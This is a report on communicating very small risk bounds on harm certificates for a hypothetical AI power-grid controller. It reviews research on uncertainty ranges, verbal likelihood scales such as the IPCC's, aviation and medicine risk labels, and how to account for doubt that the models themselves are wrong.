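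The engineers could present their uncertainty as a single vague estimate, "between 0.02 and 3 in a million", or as a disagreement, "one model gives 0.02 in a million and another gives 3". Both have the same endpoints, but people may respond to them differently. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared two sources that gave the same vague message with two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, where the vague and conflicting messages were equally uninformative. People generally preferred the sources that agreed and found the conflicting ones less credible. Other experiments suggest that people also make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict, perhaps because they feel they have to pick one estimate and the worst seems the most prudent.

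This might tempt a company to report only a range and hide its models' separate estimates, but the benefit would probably be small. When the outcome was bad, Smithson's participants split almost evenly between preferring conflict and preferring vagueness. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports an experiment in which people chose between a guaranteed sum of money and a larger, uncertain one. They treated two sources that gave, say, 25% and 75% much as they treated a range from 25% to 75%. They showed a strong dislike of conflict only when they had to choose directly between the two forms of uncertainty, which a resident reading one certificate doesn't have to do.

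Listing the models' three figures separately also helps understanding, because it gives readers less reason to assume that the values in between are likely or that they cluster around the middle. The grid case also differs somewhat from the disagreements between rival experts that Smithson studied, because its models come from one team that can explain why they differ.

### Does a range cost trust?

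In the early 1990s, the EPA wanted its staff to describe uncertainty more fully, partly because it hoped this would raise public confidence. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, tested whether it would, using probabilities close to the controller's. They wrote news stories about an invented chemical, "butydin", that had leaked from a waste site into drinking water. The agency in the story put the extra cancer risk at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Some versions added a range from zero to ten times the estimate, so the range around 1 in a million ended at 1 in 100,000.

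In one study of 180 people, many misreported whether a story gave a single estimate of a risk or a range, even though they could look back at the story while answering. Of those who noticed the risk in the story with a single estimate, 48% said it had given a range, and 20% of those who read an added paragraph about the range said the story had given a single number. Only 92 people identified both the risk and its format correctly, and among them the range increased concern.

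| Response | Single estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The information about the risk is uncertain | 28% | 54% |
| The risk is high | 14% | 34% |
| Somewhat or very worried | 58% | 73% |

The rise in concern was reasonable, because the range included a figure ten times higher than the estimate. In an earlier experiment with 272 people, some stories said only that the true risk could be lower than the estimate, perhaps zero, and this had no detectable effect. A range on the grid certificate would also extend only downward from the bound of 3 in a million, so it may alarm people less than the butydin range did.

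Of the 56 people who read a range and recognised it, 66% agreed that it made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent. One member of a focus group called the agency "honest imbeciles". Others were suspicious. One ignored the possibility of zero risk, reasoning that the agency would not have reported a risk that might not exist. Another said that people who did not want to worry would find a reason not to in the range. In a final experiment with 217 people, the range had no significant effect on judgements of honesty or competence. Political outlook and general trust in government predicted those judgements much better.

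Larger experiments have since found that numerical ranges do little damage to trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested 5,780 people in five experiments on topics such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Across the first four, adding a range to an estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range noticed the added uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less.

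Opinions about the subject did not change these effects. People who opposed immigration trusted the migration figures less to begin with, but a range did not lower their trust any more than it lowered other people's. This is consistent with the American experiments on climate change and gun laws, because people who trust a range equally can still imagine different values inside it.

The third experiment, with 1,200 people, was less favourable to harm certificates. It compared a fall in unemployment "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" with a fall "by between 17,000 and 215,000". The version with the estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but the version without it reduced trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a range together with an estimate. The grid engineers have no such estimate. Inventing one might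 gain them some trust, but it would encourage readers to think that values near it were the most likely.

The missing estimate may not have caused the loss of trust, because "116,000 (±99,000)", which includes an estimate, lowered trust by about as much in the same experiment. No format significantly lowered trust in the civil servants who produced the figures.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, studied the question in the context of the pandemic, using an international experiment with 10,519 people. They describe a growing body of research in which openness about statistical uncertainty does not undermine credibility. Some researchers worked on both this paper and the 2020 one, so the two are not fully independent. The main doubt is whether the findings apply to much wider ranges. The widest range in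 the 2020 experiments had an upper end about 13 times its lower end, and most were far narrower, while the controller's upper end is 150 times its lower end. The 2020 experiments also dealt with measurable facts, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle.

### Drawing a range across powers of ten

Even on a 15-centimetre linear axis that ends at 3 in a million, model A would lie 1 millimetre from the left edge and look like zero. A logarithmic axis would separate the three models clearly, as a logarithmic risk ladder does.

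But a bar from A to C would suggest a different risk on each axis. Someone who takes the middle of the bar as a best guess would read 1.5 in a million from the linear axis and 0.24 in a million from the logarithmic one. The designer's choice of axis would therefore determine that reader's estimate, probably unintentionally.

Research offers little guidance on how people read such a chart. Freeman and colleagues compared linear and logarithmic risk ladders, but for a single risk of 12% rather than a range. Johnson and Slovic showed a small focus group two bar charts that ran from zero to 1 in 100, with the best estimate of 1 in 1,000 near the bottom of one and near the top of the other. The group thought the risk seemed higher when the estimate was placed higher. The two charts were prompted by a disagreement in an earlier group about where the estimate belonged. One member wanted 1 in 1,000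 close to zero because it is much less than 1 in 100, as on a linear axis. Another wanted the two risks side by side because both are "a long way from zero", which is closer to how a logarithmic axis works, since it cannot show zero.

The focus group liked a bell curve best and found it more honest than the bars, but a bell curve would misrepresent the evidence for the controller. Three separate dots on a logarithmic axis would match that evidence better than a curve or a bar, because they leave the space between the models empty. A label showing that model C's risk is 150 times model A's could help readers who would otherwise judge the difference by the distance between the dots.

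## Can standard words such as "exceptionally unlikely" carry tiny probabilities?

A certificate could state the risk in words instead of bounds, ranges and charts. "A deadly blackout is exceptionally unlikely" is short and has no zeros to miscount. Several organisations describe risks this way using a likelihood scale, a table that ties fixed phrases to ranges of probability. But on the best-known scales, a single phrase covers everything below 1%, or even below 10%, and 1% is more than 3,000 times the grid controller's bound.

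### Where the scales stop

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Teigen compares it with the scales used by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, and by NATO in its intelligence work.

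| IPCC (2010) | NATO (2016) | EFSA (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | – | Almost impossible: 0–1% |
| – | – | Extremely unlikely: 1–5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Highly unlikely: less than 10% | Very unlikely: 5–10% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 10–33% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–90% |
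| Very likely: 90–100% | Highly likely: more than 90% | Very likely: 90–95% |
| – | – | Extremely likely: 95–99% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | – | Almost certain: 99–100% |

On the IPCC scale, harms with probabilities of 9 in 1,000 and 3 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 3,000 times more probable. The three grid models would also share a label on each of these scales. If the engineers ruled out model C and their bound fell from 3 to 0.4 in a million, the certificate's wording would not change.

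The IPCC steps also overlap. A probability of 3 in a million is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely", because all three ranges start at zero. An author could correctly call such an event "unlikely", and a reader could reasonably take that to mean a chance of 1 in 4. EFSA's steps do not overlap, so "unlikely" in an EFSA opinion excludes any probability below 10%.

The IPCC scale was not meant for figures like the controller's. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors with enough information should preferably give a probability distribution or a numerical range without the standard phrases. They also encourage authors to report improbable extremes, with numbers where possible, because rare outcomes with large effects can matter a great deal. Engineers who followed this advice would report their estimate of 3 in a million without the phrase.

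### Low likelihood or unknown likelihood?

The IPCC kept the same guidance for its Sixth Assessment, which it began publishing in 2021, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the panel's language. The history also describes how awkwardly earlier reports handled improbable disasters. The Fourth Assessment left out the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets and merely noted the omission. A town that builds its levees for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise will build them much lower than one that plans for the top.

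In the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC had a separate name for such cases, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which it defined as outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known" but whose effects could be severe. The term applies both when scientists have good evidence that a collapse has a 1 in 1,000 chance and when they have no idea how probable it is. The IPCC avoids this confusion elsewhere on the scale, since Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability.

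Scientists who met in Paris in November 2025 agreed that the term "low likelihood" was misleading. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), the workshop's report, explains that the term gives the false impression that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it to be low. The participants proposed the name "High Impact Potential" events to avoid implying any probability, but their proposal is not IPCC policy. A company could create the same false impression by writing "exceptionally unlikely" about a harm that its engineers had been unable to model.

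The Seventh Assessment has not changed the scale so far. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, noted that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared for participants in a February workshop, still refers to the 2010 guidance. The old name is also still in the title of the chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points in IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026). The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of that volume's first draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026, so its authors can still change the wording.

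### What readers think the phrases mean

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's scale in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). People read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought the authors meant. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. On average, they took "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as at most 10%, to mean more than 10%.

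Printing the numbers beside the words helped. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, summarises that research and reports that people's answers agreed with the IPCC's meaning 40% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, compared with 27% when they had a link to the table. People followed the link only about 1 time in 8.

Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 924 people, most of them Australian, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when they also saw the numbers in brackets. A link to the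 table or a pop-up note made no substantial difference. The gain isn't directly comparable with Budescu's because the two teams scored the answers differently.

Neither experiment used a phrase for the lowest step, but Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) did in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*. They showed 196 Americans and 198 British students IPCC predictions, including one that the Greenland ice sheet was "exceptionally unlikely" to disintegrate almost completely. Participants could open the official definitions with a button on each page, but only 59% of the Americans and 31% of the students gave estimates within the official range of 0 to 1%.

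People answered on a slider that moved in whole percentages, so the smallest answer above zero was 1%. The experiment therefore cannot show whether anyone takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean a few in a million. It does show that many readers take the phrase to mean more than 1%, and a resident who read the grid certificate that way would overestimate the bound by a factor of thousands.

### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

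A phrase can also mislead people who have the right number in mind. "Unlikely" has negative directionality, meaning that it draws attention to the event not happening, whereas "a small possibility" draws attention to it happening. All three organisations use negative phrases for low probabilities. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in eight experiments with 4,150 people.

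In the second experiment, 481 British residents read forecasts that contained one of the two phrases. In one task, they saw a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise and had to complete a sentence with a suitable amount.

| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that readers inferred | 24% | 19% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
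| Chose a sea-level rise that no model predicted | 60% | 11% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Thought the scientist agreed with colleagues | 22% | 47% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability, yet most people used it for outcomes outside the range of the models. About 86% of people answered all three questions about the graph correctly, and they chose out-of-range values as often as everyone else, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result. Of the people who chose such values, 46% thought the scientist was disagreeing with others, compared with 30% of the rest. This fits ordinary conversation, where people often say "that's unlikely" in reply to someone who has claimed too much.

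That experiment was set in an imagined round-table discussion, which could have encouraged people to look for disagreement. In the third experiment, Juanchich and colleagues therefore put the phrases into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many scientists out of 100 would agree. "A small possibility" again suggested more agreement. The difference was 1.17 standard deviations for a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, but only 0.21 for a forecast of less rain in Africa.

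IPCC authors often avoid "unlikely" by describing the opposite outcome as "likely". In the Sixth Assessment report that Juanchich and colleagues examined, "likely" appeared 26 times more often than "unlikely". The team's fifth experiment tested this switch to "likely", and a purely numerical alternative, on 802 people, who all read a forecast about global warming of 3 °C.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on warming reaching 3 °C | Average concern |
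|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range worked like the positive phrase, which is encouraging for certificates that state a number. The "likely not" wording did no better than "unlikely". None of the wordings significantly affected how concerned people were, contrary to what Juanchich and colleagues expected. One participant remarked that the negative wording could be alarming because it sounded like denial. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, the positive phrase did raise concern, so the evidence on concern is mixed. The phrase's effect on perceived agreement was weaker or absent when the forecast went beyond what people already expected.

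Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought". Their evidence is strong for the kind of risk they tested, but readers in the first two experiments took the phrases to mean about 15% to 24%, or 50,000 to 80,000 times the controller's bound. The 2020 study gives a reason to doubt that the advice applies to probabilities that small. When people judged statements about a pupil's chances of passing a test, replacing "very unlikely" or "unlikely" with positive wording shifted their attention toward the event happening, but replacing "exceptionally unlikely" had no significant effect. An "exceptionally small chance" may sound so small that it also makes people think of the event not happening.

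### Landslide warnings

If a positive phrase makes people think about the danger, it may also make them more cautious. The 2020 study tested this with a game in which 55 students read a landslide warning and decided whether to evacuate. They gained 20 points for evacuating correctly and lost 5 for evacuating needlessly. If they stayed, they gained nothing when the slope held and lost 50 points when it gave way. The warnings expressed probabilities of 1%, 10%, 33% and 66%, using either the IPCC's phrases or positive ones.

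If the probability of a landslide is p, evacuating earns 20p − 5(1 − p) points on average, and staying loses 50p. Evacuating is better when p is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. Players should therefore have evacuated at every level except the lowest.

| Outcome | IPCC phrases | Positive phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide happened | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated, and no landslide happened | 17% | 31% |
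| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive phrases but earned more points, because most of the extra mistakes lost them few points. This result depends on the scoring. If a needless evacuation had lost players 50 points instead of 5, evacuating would have been the better choice only when the chance of a landslide was above 42%, and extra caution would have lost them many points. Rejecting a safe AI controller also has a downside, so a phrase that makes officials more cautious does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

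At the 1% level, the closest to the controller's risk, players still evacuated more often with the positive phrase, although staying was the better choice. No landslide happened at that level, so the game did not test how people would react after a rare disaster. Players found the IPCC's phrases more useful for making decisions but trusted the positive phrases more. They also blamed the forecaster less if the warning had used a positive phrase, when they imagined that a community had stayed and suffered a landslide.

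### Scales for rarer events

Drug and aviation regulators have scales of standard phrases that go well below 1%. In European medicine leaflets, the phrases refer to the share of patients who get a side effect. In the certification of large passenger aircraft, they refer to the average probability of a failure per flight hour.

| Scale | Phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine leaflets | Very common | At least 1 in 10 patients |
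| | Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| | Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| | Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| | Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Aircraft failures | Probable | More than 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| | Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| | Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million |
| | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

Regulators require a failure that would destroy an aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which means about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from accident records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of those. That left 1 in 10 million per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different failures of this severity and divided the risk among them. An airliner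 that flies 3,000 hours a year would reach a yearly risk of 3 in a million from one such failure, the same as the controller's bound.

These scales still would not separate the three grid models. The controller runs 8,760 hours a year, so a bound of 3 in a million per year is about 0.34 in a billion per hour. That counts as "extremely improbable", and so do the lower figures from models A and B. If the medicine scale applied to system-years, all three would be "very rare". Like the IPCC's scale, both have an open-ended lowest step, and the controller's risk falls into it.

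Patients often misread the verbal risk labels used for medicines. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told heart patients about pancreatitis, a side effect that affects 0.04% of users. Patients who read that it was "rare" put their chance at 18% on average, about 450 times the true figure. Those who read the percentage put it at about 2%, which was still about 50 times too high. Teigen notes that organisations seldom test such verbal scales on readers, and that the tests often find large gaps between the official meaning and the one people infer.

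The medicine labels seem to make people overestimate a risk, so a patient who reads "rare" as 18% may refuse a useful drug. "Unlikely" seems to have the opposite effect, and a resident who reads that a flood is "unlikely" may stop thinking about it. A phrase describing the risk from the grid controller could do both, leading some residents to infer a probability far above the bound and others to dismiss the danger.

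### Why engineers can use words that mislead passengers

In aviation, the regulator's guidance defines "extremely improbable." The severity of a failure determines when the term applies, and for complex systems engineers must support it with a calculation. Engineers therefore read the phrase as the name of a requirement, while passengers, who see none of this, read it as ordinary English and take it for a forecast.

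Training alone does not explain the difference. Wintle and colleagues mention that weather forecasters learn to link particular phrases with particular numbers, yet their interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes. The engineers are probably protected because the number stays in the file. If two of them interpret "extremely remote" differently, they will find out when they compare their calculations, whereas two residents who interpret a phrase on a certificate differently may never find out.

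Officials could learn an AI scale in the same way if they receive the calculation along with the label. A minister who reads only a one-page summary is, like the passenger, likely to see the label without the calculation.

### An AI scale with steps of ten

AI developers already describe catastrophic risks with phrases such as "very low", and a common scale would at least require them to state which probabilities they mean. To be useful for harm certificates, the scale would need levels for tiny probabilities that existing scales lack. One simple design would give each power of ten its own level, so that level 5 means a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per system-year, level 6 means at most 1 in a million, and so on.

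| Level | Chance of the harm per system-year | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – |
| 5 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | C |
| 6 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | B |
| 7 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A |

This scale separates the three models. The controller would get level 5 because the certificate reports the upper probability. If the engineers could rule out model C, the controller would rise to level 6. Levels also suit estimates that are accurate only to the nearest power of ten, where "3 in a million" would look more exact than it is. A numbered level has no direction, so it also avoids the problem with "unlikely".

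Finding words for the levels would be harder. English has many phrases for tiny chances, but few people could say whether "extremely unlikely" is more or less probable than "exceptionally unlikely", let alone by how much. Teigen points out that an ordered list helps, because even a vague word such as "possible" makes sense when it appears between "likely" and "unlikely". But a resident who reads a single certificate sees only one phrase, without the list that would show where it ranks.

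Numbered levels have problems too, because they can reward a small reduction in risk more than a large one. A company that cut its bound from 9 to 1.1 in a million, a reduction of 88%, would stay at level 5. Cutting it from 1.1 to 0.9, a reduction of 18%, would earn a better level. Companies would therefore have a reason to work on whichever systems were just above a boundary, or to adjust a model until the result fell below it.

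People can also bargain over labels. *Uncertainty* describes how governments argued about standard phrases in 2021 while approving a summary of the Sixth Assessment line by line. Saudi Arabia objected to "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's standard terms, and argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". A company and a regulator could argue similarly over whether a controller deserved level 5 or level 6, even if they agreed on all the numbers.

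Levels can also hide how much risks differ, as a logarithmic risk ladder can. They depend on the unit of exposure too. One controller operating for one year is at level 5, but 1,000 controllers over the same year have a combined limit of 0.3%, which is level 2. A brochure that said "level 5" without the unit would be as misleading as one that said "3 in a million" without it, and fewer readers would notice the omission.

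A scale like this would probably work for regulators who need to sort many certificates quickly, much as aviation's terms do. Nobody appears to have tested one on the public, and the experiments with climate phrases and medicine labels give little reason to expect that a label would work better than a number. Replacing "at most 3 in a million per system-year" with "level 5" saves a few words but raises the maximum risk the certificate allows from 3 to 10 in a million. Printing both keeps the lower limit, but the number then provides most of the information.

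## How should doubt about the model be shown beside the number?

Whether the grid certificate reads "at most 3 in a million" or "level 5", it covers only the risk calculated from the three world models. It leaves out model doubt, the chance that the models or the argument behind the certified number is wrong. The full claim includes the condition that at least one of the models is adequate, but not how likely that condition is to fail. With a bound this small, model doubt may account for most of the risk.

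### Adding model doubt to the bound

When a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that among a billion arguments that look sound, many are likely to contain hidden flaws. They use a basic rule of probability to calculate how much such flaws matter.

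Let H be the harm and S the case in which the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of harm has two parts:

P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S)

Each part equals the probability of harm in that case multiplied by the probability of the case:

P(H) = P(H given S) × P(S) + P(H given not S) × P(not S)

A harm certificate limits only P(H given S), which for the grid controller is at most 3 in a million per system-year. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of the three models is adequate, and that the controller would then have a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a deadly blackout. The total is

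0.000003 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013

or about 13 in a million, over four times the certified bound. Model doubt contributes 10 of the 13. If a deadly blackout did happen, the chance that the models had been inadequate would be at least 77%.

With these inputs, better results within the models reduce the total only slightly. Ruling out model C lowers the certified bound by 87% but the total by only 20%, to 10.4 in a million. Even a proof that the harm never occurs in any of the models would leave the total at 10 in a million. Engineers who discard model C too readily also make it more likely that no remaining model is adequate. If that chance doubled to 1 in 500, the total would rise to 20.4 in a million, even though the certified bound had fallen.

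The correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities. Adding 10 in a million to a risk of 10% gives 10.001%, which would hardly affect any decision. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would create a disastrous black hole. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a mistake in the argument would be 10²⁸ times that figure.

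### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Other researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions probably understate the problem, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff got about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill. Ord and colleagues therefore thought it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

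Small chances of error add up over a long argument. The physicists who calculated the 2-in-a-billion bound for the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the bound.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail. The examples for the controller are invented.

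| Part | A past failure | What could go wrong for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity | Large grids behave in a way that engineers do not yet know about |
| Model | Designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb left out the effect of lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | The models leave out a link between neighbouring grids |
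| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones | The verifier's code contains a bug |

The probability that the argument is sound is P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct). A proof that people or computers can check would greatly reduce the chance of a calculation error, but it would not make the theory or the model more accurate. The condition in the grid certificate covers inadequate models but does not cover calculation errors, so a bug could make the bound wrong even if all three models were adequate.

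### Are the inputs only guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows the chance that all the models are wrong, or how dangerous the controller would be if they were. Reasonable people could choose very different figures, which would change the total.

| Chance that no model is adequate | Total if the yearly chance of harm is then 1 in 1,000 | Total if it is 1 in 100 | Total if it is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
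| 1 in 10,000 | 3.1 in a million | 4 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 in a million | 13 in a million | 103 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 13 in a million | 103 in a million | 1,003 in a million |

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises a similar practice in debates about existential risk, where writers assign a non-trivial probability to an implausible claim without substantial new evidence. It says such figures need extensive argument. By that standard, an official who enters 1 in 100 for the controller should have to defend that figure.

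*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using rough figures anyway. The engineers who warned against launching the shuttle Challenger also had no large statistical trials. Decision-makers often have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This argument is persuasive up to a point, although it doesn't make 13 in a million a measurement. A regulator who ignores model doubt is in effect entering zero, which is harder to defend than almost any figure in the table.

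The formula is more useful for working backwards from a tolerable risk. Ord and colleagues set a maximum acceptable number of expected deaths and asked which values of the two unknown inputs would keep the total below it. Suppose the grid regulator tolerates a risk of 10 in a million per year. The certified bound accounts for 3, so model doubt may add at most 7. If the chance that no model is adequate is 1 in 1,000, the controller's risk in that case must be at most 0.7% per year.

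Engineers could test a figure of that size without relying on the models. About 430 system-years without a deadly blackout would show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk was below 0.7%. Testing the certified bound would take about a million system-years. The shorter record would still miss a flaw that appears only in a once-a-century storm, or only when many grids use the controller.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for most probabilities, the true risk could be lower than the models predict as well as higher. But they point out that when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The controller's risk can be at most 3 in a million below the bound, but much further above it.

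A second, independent argument for the same bound would greatly reduce doubt about the model, though some would remain. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in a million, and model doubt then adds just 0.01 in a million to the controller's risk. The benefit would be much smaller if the two arguments came from teams that shared data or software.

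Ord and colleagues accept that their reasoning could be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that regulators should use the bound as stated and a 10% chance that they should use 13 in a million, the weighted average would be 4 in a million, still a third above the bound.

### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Most organisations describe doubt about the evidence in words instead of adding it to the number. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) call uncertainty about a fact, quantity or hypothesis "direct", and uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it "indirect". If somebody flips a coin and covers it, the 50% chance of heads expresses direct uncertainty. If the coin might have two heads, there is also indirect uncertainty, because the 50% itself may be wrong.

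Communicators usually express direct uncertainty as a probability or a range, and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats or a rating. The gap between the controller's 0.02 and 3 in a million is direct uncertainty, even though it comes from a disagreement between models. The possibility that all three models are wrong is indirect. GRADE, a widely used rating for indirect uncertainty in medicine, ranks the quality of the evidence for a treatment's effects from "very low" to "high".

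Van der Bles and colleagues warn against merging the two kinds of uncertainty in one label. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each causes cancer is about equally strong. Many people concluded that the two were equally dangerous. A safety grade that combined the controller's bound with the quality of its models would create the same problem, because readers could not tell a low risk based on weak evidence from a higher risk based on strong evidence.

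Experts can sometimes turn caveats into numbers. In one medical method, they estimate how far weaknesses in each study may have biased its result and widen the range around the treatment's effect accordingly. Van der Bles and colleagues find this promising, but note that people have to accept expert judgement in numerical form. The formula from Ord and colleagues also requires people to accept this.

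### What readers do with a quality label

Quality-of-evidence labels change how much people trust a number, mainly when the label is "low". In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents Covid-19 infection. In the second of their two experiments, 1,191 people saw the graphic with a "high" or "low" quality-of-evidence label, or with no label, and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

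| Label | Average trust in the information | Average perceived effectiveness of eye protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |

The "low" label significantly reduced both ratings compared with no label, but the "high" label made no significant difference. Without a label, people responded much as if the evidence were good.

*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, reports a similar pattern with a risk. Its three experiments gave a total of 6,489 British residents an estimate of how many people with a positive Covid-19 test would die, which was 8 in 100 in the first experiment. In the third, a plain "low" label reduced trust by 0.31 standard deviations and willingness to use the figure in decisions by 0.28. A "high" label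 had no significant effect on either.

Participants who read that the quality "could be high or could be low" were about as unwilling to use the figure as those who read that it was low. Adding a reason for a label, such as disagreement between experts or a lack of data, made no detectable difference. The team suggests that a one-word rating may be a strong enough signal to outweigh the explanation, or that people didn't find the fatality rate personally relevant enough to care about the reason.

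Given these results, companies have a motive to leave out a bad rating, because giving no rating works almost as well as giving a good one. Schneider and colleagues measured trust and intended use, not whether people thought the true fatality rate was higher or lower than stated, so their results don't show how a "low" label would change a reader's estimate of the controller's risk. A resident who distrusts "3 in a million" may assume the danger is greater, or may ignore the number and rely on what they already think of the company.

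### The IPCC's confidence scale

The IPCC rates indirect uncertainty on a separate scale from likelihood. Authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgements into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Evidence counts as more robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

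The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues ties the two scales together. It lets authors state a likelihood only when they know enough.

| What authors know | What they should state |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood | The evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence where possible, with any assumptions |
| A range | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise only confidence |
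| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |

In the last case, authors can omit the confidence level. Under a similar rule for harm certificates, a bound without a rating would mean that the engineers had high confidence in it. Schneider's participants interpreted a missing rating the same way, so the rule would work well if engineers followed it.

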